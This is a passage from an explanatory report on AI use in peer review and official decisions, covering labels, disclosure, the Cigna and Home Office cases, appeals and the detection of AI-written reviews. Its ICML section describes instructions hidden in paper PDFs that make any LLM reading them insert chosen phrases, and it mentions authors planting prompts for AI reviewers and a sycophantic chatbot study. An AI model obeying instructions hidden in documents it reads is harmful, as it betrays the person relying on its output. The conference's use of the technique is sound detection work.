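Stronger wording doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they remained about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. This shows that people can trust an AI less and still be influenced by it about as much. The result may not fully carry over to peer review, because flattery is probably harder to discount than criticism of somebody else's paper.

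That distinction may explain some of the conflicting evidence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. However, people may still be moved by an argument they call unpersuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of a message's quality didn't reliably track its effect. Style also affected ratings in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), where 285 participants rated unlabelled advice in a financial planner's style above the same advice in an AI's style on eight of ten measures. A reviewer who rewords an AI's objection in an expert's voice may therefore make it more convincing and harder to trace.

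Professionals can show the same gap between opinion and behaviour. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Half the labels attributed the advice to an AI and half to an experienced radiologist, so any difference came from the label alone.

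The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label didn't significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, whatever its label. Among the radiologists, 27.5% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 41.7% of the other physicians. Each person received only two wrong pieces of advice, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the label.

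A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did find an effect, but in the other direction. Physicians were more accurate when the label attributed the advice to an AI. The advice in that study was apparently all correct, so the AI label seems to have made people follow it more. An organiser who adds a label to make staff cautious could therefore make them more likely to follow the AI's advice.

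The most encouraging result comes from *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, in which 40 people read news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both kinds of disclosure led them to check sources more often, but only the detailed kind lowered their trust. The study is small and covers news reading rather than adjudication, but adjudicators need labels that prompt them to check. This is a good reason to put the quoted passage or page number beside each claim, so that a reader who doubts the claim can check it immediately.

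None of these experiments tested claim-level labels, which may well do better than general ones because they give readers something specific to discount. Until somebody tests them on real panels, an organiser should expect a label to make the AI's influence traceable but shouldn't count on it to reduce that influence. Reducing it requires limits on what the AI contributes and rules about when people see those contributions.

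### Why honest disclosure is costly

An institution can label its own AI reports however it likes, but a reviewer who discloses AI use takes a personal risk. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who didn't. According to their research paper, *The transparency dilemma*, this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory and however it was framed. Favourable attitudes to technology reduced the loss of trust but didn't remove it. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people still expecting human effort in writing and thinking, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate.

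They also found that trust falls even further when a third party exposes the AI use. This makes honesty the better policy for anyone who expects to be found out, but not for everyone. If disclosure costs D in lost trust, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is p, concealment is cheaper on average when

p × E < D

If being found out harms someone twice as much as disclosing AI use would, hiding it is in their interest whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. A reviewer who has lightly reworded a chatbot's objection may reasonably think the chance is much lower. Some people will disclose anyway because they are honest, and they will be worse off for it unless the disclosure rule protects them.

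Evidence from publishing is consistent with this, although it concerns authors more than reviewers. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) cites an experiment in which disclosing AI assistance lowered a manuscript's average rating and made ratings more varied, especially when AI had generated content. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. Ye describes interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists commonly used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy. When everyone hides how they use AI, a newsroom or a panel can't work out which uses are harmless.

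Li examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. Nine of the ten required authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth banned AI-generated text. Only the publisher Wiley stated that AI use was not in itself grounds for rejection, and it did so in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never read. Li proposes four protections:

- reviewer guidelines should rule out rejecting a paper or lowering its score just because the authors disclosed AI use
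- reviewers should have guidance on how to read a disclosure
- the guidance should distinguish between kinds of use, from minor editing to generating content
- authors should be able to complain if they think a disclosure affected the outcome.

A similar rule for reviewers would also need to distinguish the reviewer from the objection. The rule should protect the reviewer, but an area chair has good reason to be wary of an AI-generated objection that nobody has checked, and should remain free to check it. Li's principle that penalizing an author requires a specific, named concern about the work adapts well to reviewers. An area chair who discounts a review should have to identify the objection that is wrong, and "the reviewer used AI" wouldn't be enough.

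Protection can't extend to every use, or a ban on AI-written reviews would mean nothing. But a conference could be more lenient with a reviewer who admits a prohibited use before the decision than with one who conceals it, for example by asking for a new review instead of rejecting the reviewer's own papers. It could also require every reviewer to complete the disclosure field, even those who used no AI, so that an entry looks less like a confession. Schilke and Reimann's results on mandatory disclosure suggest that reviewers who disclose AI use would still lose some trust.

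### When "human-reviewed" promises too much

A label can also lead readers to trust AI text more than they should. AAAI had its senior reviewers inspect the AI reviews for ethical violations and inappropriate content. A conference that did the same could truthfully call its AI reviews "human-reviewed", even if nobody had checked any of their claims against the papers. An area chair who saw that label might reasonably assume somebody else had checked the claims, and so not check them.

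A person's name seems to increase trust. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues in which participants rated AI-generated medical answers as highly as doctors' answers or higher, but trusted answers more when they were attributed to doctors. Attributing an answer to a doctor assisted by AI brought no significant improvement. So the greater danger may be a label that names only the person, as when an official signs an AI-written assessment.

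Human review can justify that trust if the reviewer does enough. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions were still hard to spot. Clinicians can also compare a note with what they remember the patient saying, whereas a grants officer who reads an AI report without opening the application has nothing to compare it with.

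An institution should therefore label AI material with a description of the review instead of "human-reviewed". If an editor only corrected the language, the label should read "edited for language, no claims checked". If somebody checked a sample, the label should give the numbers. Suppose an AI makes 200 claims across a funding round, and an officer checks 20 at random and finds no mistakes. If 14% of all the claims were wrong, the officer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none of the mistakes (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The label "20 of 200 claims checked, none wrong" lets a panel member work out that more than two dozen mistakes could remain, and check the claim that matters for the application in front of them.

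## Making the decision and giving reasons for it

A good label shows an area chair which objections came from an AI and which of those somebody has checked. The area chair still has to decide what to recommend and explain why. Editors and caseworkers did this long before LLMs, and most of the work hasn't changed. The new difficulty is that an AI report contains ready-made reasons, which a busy person can copy into a decision letter without checking whether they are true.

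### From the file to the reasons

A decision-maker can use an AI report and still decide the case by working in this order:

1. Read the case itself. For a paper, that means the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply. For a benefits claim, it means the application and the evidence.
2. Write down a provisional outcome and the reasons for it.
3. Open the AI report, pick out the claims that would affect the outcome if they were true, and check each one against the file.
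4. Write the final reasons from the file, with page numbers.
5. Record which AI claims the decision followed, which it rejected, and why.

Reading the case first limits anchoring, and it is also the main protection against whatever the AI report leaves out.

An AI review can easily raise more than 30 concerns, so the decision-maker needs a way to tell when to stop checking. They can stop once they would make the same decision whether all the unchecked claims were true or all were false. Until then, they should check the most serious remaining claim and ask again. They need to consider the unchecked claims together because small concerns can add up and change the outcome even if none would do so by itself.

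The final reasons should stand without the AI report. A simple test is to remove the AI report from the file and give a colleague the decision letter and the rest of the file. The letter passes if the colleague can confirm every factual reason from what remains. A reason can pass even if it first came from an AI. Ye requires that the decision-maker be able to defend the judgment, and the colleague's check is better evidence of this than a signature.

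An AI can also help write the letter, if it works from the decision-maker's own notes and the decision-maker deletes any reason the AI adds.

### One paper and three objections

In this fictional example, a conference receives a paper on predicting which patients will soon return to hospital. The authors claim their model works on new patients and beats the standard method by 6 percentage points. Their data cover 12,000 hospital visits, three for each of 4,000 patients. They trained the model on a random 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The reviewers like the paper. The area chair reads it and writes down a provisional recommendation to accept, because the problem matters and the improvement is large.

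The area chair then opens the AI report, which makes three objections:

- The same patients appear in the training data and the test data, so the test doesn't show how well the model works on new patients.
- The authors used the test data to choose the model's settings, which would inflate the results.
- The text gives the model's accuracy as 81.4%, but the results table gives 81.1%.

The overlap between patients would undermine the paper's main claim, so the area chair turns to Section 4, which confirms that the authors divided the data by visit. To see how much this matters, the area chair works out how often a patient in the test data also appears in the training data. Each test visit belongs to a patient with two other visits, and each of those had an 80% chance of going into the training data. The chance that at least one did is

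1 − 0.2² = 0.96

About 96% of the test visits come from patients whose other visits helped to train the model. No reviewer had raised this, so the authors have had no chance to answer it, and the area chair asks them about it before going further. The authors rerun the experiment with the data split by patient. The improvement falls from 6 points to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

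The AI's objection about the settings would also be serious if it were true, but it is wrong. According to page 6, the authors chose the settings with a separate set of visits taken from the training data, so the area chair drops the objection. The mismatch in the accuracy figures is real, but either figure leads to the same conclusion.

| AI objection | What the area chair checked | Finding | Effect on the decision |
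|---|---|---|---|
| Patients appear in both sets of data | Section 4, the overlap calculation and the authors' new results | True | Changed it from accept to reject |
| Authors chose settings with the test data | Page 6 | False | None |
| Accuracy figures don't match | Page 7 and the results table | True but minor | None; authors should correct it |

The table is the internal record. The letter to the authors needs less:

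> You claim that the model predicts readmission for new patients, but the experiment in Section 4 doesn't test this. You divided the data by visit, so about 96% of the test visits belong to patients who also appear in the training data. When you divided the data by patient, the improvement fell from 6 points to 1, and the confidence interval includes zero. The evidence therefore doesn't support the paper's main claim, so I recommend rejection. Page 7 and the results table also give different accuracy figures. Please correct this, although it didn't affect my recommendation. I learned of the patient overlap from an AI report, then confirmed it in Section 4 and did the calculation myself.

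A hurried area chair could have written instead that the evaluation suffered from patient overlap, tuning on the test data and inconsistent reporting. One of those three reasons is false, even though the sentence looks thorough and supports the right outcome. The authors would notice the false reason at once and have good reason to doubt the other two. The sentence also makes a typing error look like a ground for rejection, and doesn't show the authors which fault they need to fix before submitting elsewhere.

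The AI report changed the outcome, but the recommendation is the area chair's own, because the area chair confirmed the objection and heard the authors' answer. An area chair who didn't know enough statistics to confirm the objection could have asked a reviewer to do it. If nobody available could confirm it, the objection shouldn't have counted against the paper.

### What the decision-maker needs

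If an area chair spends two hours reading each paper and 15 minutes on each of three AI claims about it, 14 papers take 38.5 hours. That is about a working week, and the chair has other duties too. One of the conference chairs whom Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed said that committee members had 8 to 15 reviews each for a single conference. Senior reviewers have less time to read papers if they must also make sure that other people's reviews aren't AI-generated, which another chair said they were now instructed to do.

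The decision-maker also needs enough expertise to tell a good objection from a bad one. The same interviewee said that experienced reviewers were getting harder to find as submissions grew, and that reviews by students early in their careers could be weaker. Inexperienced people have the most to gain from an AI report and are the least able to catch its mistakes, as the experiment with radiologists and false suggestions showed. An organiser who is short of experts should probably assign the available ones to the disputed AI claims instead of spreading their time evenly over all cases.

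The decision-maker should be able to see everything the AI received, as well as any evidence it didn't receive. A caseworker who gets only an AI summary of a disability claim can't tell that the summary omits a specialist's letter.

Finally, the decision-maker must be free to go against the AI's advice without penalty. Doing so shouldn't take more paperwork than agreeing, need a supervisor's approval or count against them in an appraisal. The institution can still question somebody who often rejects good advice, but it should be just as ready to question somebody who never rejects any advice. A person without these four things is there mainly to take the blame, as the moral crumple zone described earlier.

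### Explanations only for disagreement

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to migrants' records and recommends actions for officials to consider. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year seeking information about it through freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept one. They also have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

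A little algebra shows how the extra work could matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a recommendation is wrong. The official dislikes wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting equally, and would spend L minutes to avoid either mistake. Rejecting also costs e minutes for the written explanation. Rejecting is then worthwhile only if

p × L > (1 − p) × L + e

which simplifies to

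p > ½ + e / (2L)

If explaining a rejection takes 5 minutes and the official would spend 20 minutes to avoid a mistake, they will reject a recommendation only if they think it is more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. They will accept one they think is 60% likely to be wrong. An exhausted official who would spend only 5 minutes to avoid a mistake will never reject anything. But if accepting requires the same explanation, the threshold returns to 50%, because both choices take the same extra time.

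Real officials don't calculate like this, and many would reject a bad recommendation however long it took. Still, the incentive only favors accepting. Measuring its effect would require data on how often officials accept recommendations and how many of those recommendations were wrong.

In its answer to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It has no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation has no effect on the migrant until an official enters the action in another system. The Home Office also said that IPIC helps choose which cases officials should work on next, but doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

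Privacy International had thought the training materials showed a wider role for the tool, since they mention deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in Britain. The Commissioner disagreed that the training guide showed this, and accepted the Home Office's account. But the Commissioner was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and wasn't investigating how officials used the tool.

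The government's answer makes IPIC sound less alarming, and the tool is advisory in the sense that its recommendations don't take effect if the official does nothing. But by the Home Office's own definition, accepting a recommendation means that the immigration action is appropriate, which is already a view about somebody's case. Encouraging staff to reject bad recommendations also does little when the form makes rejecting them slower than accepting them.

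Explanations for rejecting the AI's recommendation can be useful because they show the people who maintain the rules where the rules go wrong. An institution can keep that benefit by asking officials for one or two sentences whether they accept or reject the recommendation. To stop them from writing "I agree" every time, the form can ask for a fact from the file that supports the decision. If that is too much work for every case, the institution can require reasons only for outcomes that harm the person concerned, whatever the AI recommended. The paperwork would then depend on what is at stake for that person, and officials couldn't avoid it by agreeing with the AI.

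### Cigna's bulk denials

A person can sign off on a decision in almost no time. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporting drew on internal records and interviews with former staff.

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. According to the former staff, the system marked claims that didn't match for denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The total review time was

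300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

At ten minutes a claim, it would have been

300,000 × 10 minutes = 50,000 hours

which is full-time work for more than 150 doctors over the same two months. The 1.2 seconds is an average from Cigna's documents, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. But another of ProPublica's figures leads to much the same conclusion. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

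Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that PxDx was simple software that matched codes, and was neither AI nor an algorithm. It said Cigna used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had received them, so nobody went without care. It also said that denials through PxDx were less than 1% of all its claims, and that most patients paid nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for a denied service. In a longer account, Cigna Healthcare adds that the system automatically approves 94% of the claims it covers, that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

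Cigna has a point about the software. Comparing codes with a list is far simpler than anything an LLM does, and this kind of mistake is easy to correct if the doctor used the wrong code. But the 94% figure doesn't support its case much, because paying a claim automatically doesn't need a doctor, and the dispute is about the other 6%. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims, which contradicts Cigna's account.

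If Muney is right, Cigna could have avoided much of the problem by being open about how it denied claims. It could have told patients that the diagnosis code on the bill wasn't on its list for that test, that no doctor had looked at their records, and that their own doctor could send another code. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, instead received a letter, signed by one of Cigna's medical directors, saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. The letter presented a mismatch between two codes as a doctor's opinion. Whether or not the software counts as AI, its output was a basis for the denial that the letter didn't acknowledge.

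ProPublica's figures also suggest that nobody opened the files because reviewing them would have cost too much. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. At that rate, a proper review would have cost more than it saved, so denying the claims made financial sense only if nobody examined them. An institution should usually pay a claim when reviewing it properly would cost more than denying it would save.

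The time pressure wasn't confined to PxDx. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 gave a handling time of four minutes for prior authorisations, which are decisions about whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. That is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but a doctor named Day recalled medical directors telling her that they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes.

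Patients sued Cigna in 2023. A federal court in California let part of the case go ahead in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Courthouse News, the judge dismissed three plaintiffs' legal claims because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm hadn't evaluated their insurance claims. A ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations are plausible. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that in August 2026 both sides were still gathering evidence and wanted more time, so the court had yet to decide whether Cigna broke the law.

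### What people learn and who hears the appeal

Van Terheyden appealed. A different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records didn't show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then took the case to a reviewer independent of Cigna, who read his medical record and found the test necessary. That was seven months after the blood test, and Cigna eventually paid.

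The Cigna doctor who heard the appeal apparently did look at the records, which the former staff say did not happen the first time. But this doctor seems to have applied the software's condition that a patient needs a diagnosis before the test is justified. A second person who applies a faulty standard will usually repeat the mistake. One case can't show that outside reviewers are generally better, but it is a good reason to allow appeals to cover the standard as well as the facts.

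Most people never appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reports in another article that a lawmaker named Rodgers wrote to Cigna about prior authorisations, for which about 80% of certain denials were overturned. Rodgers argued that if PxDx denials were similar, policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should cover. The comparison is weak because the two processes differ and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Still, an institution shouldn't treat a low appeal rate as evidence that its decisions are right.

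People can challenge a decision only if they know what it was based on. Some have a legal right to an explanation, as discussed earlier, but any decision letter can give the reasons, the evidence behind each one, what the AI contributed, and where and by when to appeal. The affected person should also be able to get the AI report, because they may be the only one who can spot a mistake in it. The Home Office uses two generative AI tools in asylum cases, one of which summarises applicants' interviews. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law information service, using these tools may breach the duty to follow a fair procedure. An applicant who doesn't know the summary exists can't point out that it left out an arrest, for example.

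An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision, can see the whole file and has the authority to reverse the outcome. At a conference, that could be another area chair. Authors have few other remedies, and Chakravorti and colleagues cite research in which resubmitted papers were more likely to be rejected.

A conference has good reason to limit appeals to identifiable errors. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, about 15% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other (101.5 of 681.5, averaged over the two committees). If rejected authors could ask for a fresh opinion, roughly one in seven would succeed just because committees disagree, so every rejected author would have a reason to ask. An appeal that points to a specific mistake is much easier to settle. If the area chair in the example had rejected the paper for tuning on the test data, the authors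 could have cited page 6, and another area chair could have confirmed the mistake in a few minutes.

The person hearing an appeal shouldn't rely on the AI report from the original decision. Having it open would anchor them to the view that the appellant is disputing. The report is also much less reliable in appeals than in ordinary cases, because people are more likely to appeal when it was wrong. Suppose an AI report is right in 95% of 10,000 denials. If 30% of the people it got wrong appeal, and 3% of the people it got right, the numbers are

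| | Denials | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| AI report was right | 9,500 | 285 |
| AI report was wrong | 500 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 435 |

The AI report was wrong in 150 of the 435 appeals, or 34%. Someone who trusts it because it is right 95% of the time will turn down many people who deserve to win. Running the same model again doesn't solve this, since it may well repeat its mistake. The person hearing the appeal should first reach a view from the file and the appellant's argument, then open the AI report to find out what went wrong.

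### Correcting more than one decision

In the same example, 350 people who were wrongly denied never appealed. If an appeal shows that the AI misreads a particular form, whoever has authority over the system should look for every other case with that form and reopen the ones the AI got wrong.

The institution must also correct the underlying record, or the next decision will repeat the error. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes a similar failure that didn't involve an AI report. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border control system with Helios. A dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time under the old system, but under Helios only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and there was no dedicated system for reporting mistakes. Within ten days, staff had sent 87 requests to the old team, which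 could no longer change the records. Staff also had instructions to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. Inaccurate information led officers to detain people wrongly for additional checks.

The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Most of those mistakes would probably have remained if staff had still had nowhere to report them.

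AI reports need a similar way to correct errors, because summaries and letters repeat their claims. When someone finds a false claim, they should mark it as withdrawn in the original report and tell everyone who received a document that repeats it. The claim numbers recommended for labels make those documents easier to find. If the AI made the mistake because a record was wrong, the record's owner has to correct it before anyone runs the AI on the case again.

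## Finding undisclosed AI use and responding to it

Labels and disclosure forms depend on people telling the truth about how they used AI, and reviewers who expect to be trusted less if they admit it have a reason to hide it. In 2026 ICML searched for reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI, and punished those it caught. ICLR also searched for AI-written reviews, but mainly to help area chairs find bad ones.

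### ICML's hidden markers

Everyone on ICML's no-LLM reviewing track had either chosen the ban or said they would accept either rule. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked whether these reviewers followed the ban.

The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any LLM that read it to include both phrases in its review. When both phrases appeared in a review from the no-LLM track, a person read the review to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer reporting the hidden text.

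The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and ICML deleted them. Fifty-one people had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Each paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's papers in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role for a paper still under review, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them.

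### Protecting honest reviewers

ICML based its method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which explains why looking for typical LLM wording is risky. Even if few reviewers use such wording, someone who naturally writes that way will trigger the test every time. People's writing also changes as they read more AI text, so old reviews are a poor guide to what a person might write now. If organisers test for randomly drawn phrases instead, a false match depends on which phrases they draw and hardly at all on the reviewer's style.

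Suppose an honest review happens to contain 10 of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among those 10 is about

(10 / 170,000)² ≈ 3.5 in a billion

Across 30,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false match, called the family-wise error rate, is about 0.0001. The inputs here are invented, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same figure for the real reviews on the no-LLM track. This rate is more useful to an organiser than an error rate per review because a small risk repeated thousands of times can still produce false accusations.

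A match shows only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point while writing the review. Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgment about the quality of these reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who read the paper carefully and used an LLM only to polish a draft would still have broken the ban, and could have had their own submission rejected, the same penalty as for a reviewer who hadn't read the paper at all.

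The method also misses many cases, so the 795 reviews are a minimum. The organisers think it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give an LLM the PDF and copy out the result. In the survey of ICML reviewers described earlier, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an LLM, even though the sample excluded the people ICML had caught.

NeurIPS adopted similar markers later in 2026, and they caused a different kind of mistake. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper. NeurIPS has been telling reviewers who report the text not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who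 don't report it won't get that message.

NeurIPS declined to discuss the markers in detail because that would make them less effective. But ICML's markers were publicly known for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people. An organiser should probably warn reviewers that it may have put markers in the files, even though it will then catch somewhat fewer people. A warning would also partly address Auer's complaint that setting traps treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

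### Rejecting a paper because of a reviewer

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy, "regardless of the merit of the submission". Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the organisers' main reason is reciprocity, since authors receive a service from their peers and should provide it in return. In their post on the violations, the organisers add that the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, and that strong action protects the trust that reviewing depends on.

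Reciprocity is a good argument for some penalty, since a paper whose nominated reviewer pasted in a chatbot's output arguably hasn't earned its own reviews. But rejecting the paper also punishes co-authors. A doctoral student could lose a year's main paper because a supervisor broke a promise while reviewing somebody else's work. The student couldn't have prevented this, because reviewers must keep the papers they review confidential.

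ICML has a similar rule for misconduct by authors, such as hiding instructions to AI reviewers in a paper. A group leader who co-authored the offending paper can lose all their other papers, even if they knew nothing about the misconduct. The organisers urge leaders to be vigilant, which is reasonable for a paper they can read before submission but doesn't much help someone whose co-author is writing a confidential review.

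The penalties were also uneven. The other 108 reviewers ICML caught lost their reviews but no papers, because they weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Deleting reviews affected people who had done nothing wrong, since area chairs sometimes had to find new reviewers for other authors' papers.

A fairer rule would let the co-authors keep their paper under review if they quickly found another qualified reviewer, and bar the offender from submitting the following year. This rule would probably deter people less, and a replacement found late might have little time to review. If a conference does reject a paper for a reviewer's conduct, the decision letter should give that as the reason, so that nobody mistakes the rejection for a judgment of the research.

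### What text classifiers can establish

An organiser who hasn't planted markers can run the reviews through a text classifier, software that estimates from the wording whether an AI wrote a text. The best-known example is *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), by a company that sells such software. Pangram classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi also ran the classifier on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated. The company says the classifier wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 human-written texts as AI-generated.

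A less accurate classifier would do serious harm at this scale. Suppose Pangram was right about the 15,899 reviews and people wrote the other 59,901. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews would then accuse the writers of

59,901 × 0.01 ≈ 600 reviews

At Pangram's claimed rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about six reviews. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI reviews are. If a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate caught all 15,899 AI reviews, its 600 or so mistakes would be less than 4% of its flags. But if only 1% of the 75,800 reviews were AI-generated, it would flag 758 reviews correctly and about 750 wrongly, so an accused reviewer would have roughly an even chance of being innocent.

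Independent tests suggest that Pangram rarely flags older human writing. In a trial by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, Pangram flagged none of ten articles published between 2020 and 2022, while another detector, Sidekicker, classed all ten as mostly AI-generated (*The Decoder*, *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*). The Guild still advises against basing any decision on a detector alone. Baumann and colleagues also report validating Pangram's ICLR labels, which they used in their study.

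NeurIPS (2026) tested Pangram, an AI-text detector, for its position paper track, which required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference reached 50%. In a test on only ten passages, Pangram didn't flag text that an LLM had only proofread or lightly edited. But the results depended heavily on passage length. 42.7% of the track's submissions scored at least 90% when Pangram examined passages of 250 to 350 words, compared with 12.7% when the passages were about 100 words. The organisers used the shorter passages to reduce the risk of overstating AI use. They then rejected 178 papers and, for another 123, asked for evidence that the authors had followed the rule, such as a version history.

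These tests used articles and papers, which are usually much longer than reviews, and length may affect a detector's results. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram classed a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written, with high confidence, but classed the whole 5,000-word essay as entirely human. He says he wrote all of it. One case can't give an error rate, but an organiser should test a detector on reviews of the usual length before acting on its results.

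Pangram has since released a newer version of its detector. The company estimates that it produces one false positive in about 24,000 human documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Even if that rate holds for reviews, the mistakes may fall repeatedly on the same people, as Rao and colleagues warn. A second flag against the same reviewer is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the detector's errors were independent.

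### Who formed the judgment

One reviewer might read a paper closely, make detailed notes in Portuguese and have an LLM turn them into an English review. Another might ask a chatbot for the same paper's weaknesses and rewrite them in their own words without opening the paper. A perfect classifier of AI-generated text would flag the first review and clear the second, although only the first contains a person's judgment.

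Emi argues that the scores do show people outsourcing their judgment. Scores were higher in ICLR reviews where Pangram detected more AI involvement, and using AI only to reword a reviewer's opinion shouldn't change the score. This argument is plausible for reviewers as a group, though lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI. An area chair can't use this pattern to determine whether a particular reviewer read the paper.

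ICLR's 2027 rule on first assessments, described earlier, should give better evidence of whether the reviewer formed the judgment, but it relies on reviewers to admit using an LLM.

### Judging the review by its claims

In 2026, ICLR treated likely AI authorship as one sign of a poor review. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs considered this alongside other aspects of quality, much as they would if a review were suspiciously short. ICLR planned to remove reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flagged their reviews as poor. It didn't want to penalise people who had made reasonable judgments and used an LLM only to help with the writing.

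An area chair can judge a review by whether its claims are specific, whether the paper supports them, and whether the reviewer can defend them. "The evaluation is insufficient" isn't specific, because the authors can't tell what is missing. "The paper never compares its method with the strongest baseline" is specific, but it is false if the comparison is in the appendix. If the comparison is missing, the area chair can ask the reviewer why it matters for the paper's main claim.

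This standard also applies to bad reviews that people write themselves. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, xz-liu describes receiving a review that listed more than 20 weaknesses, several of them factually wrong, and gave the lowest possible score with the highest possible confidence. xz-liu suspected an LLM but had no proof, and argues that none was needed because conferences should remove careless or hostile reviewers whatever tools they use.

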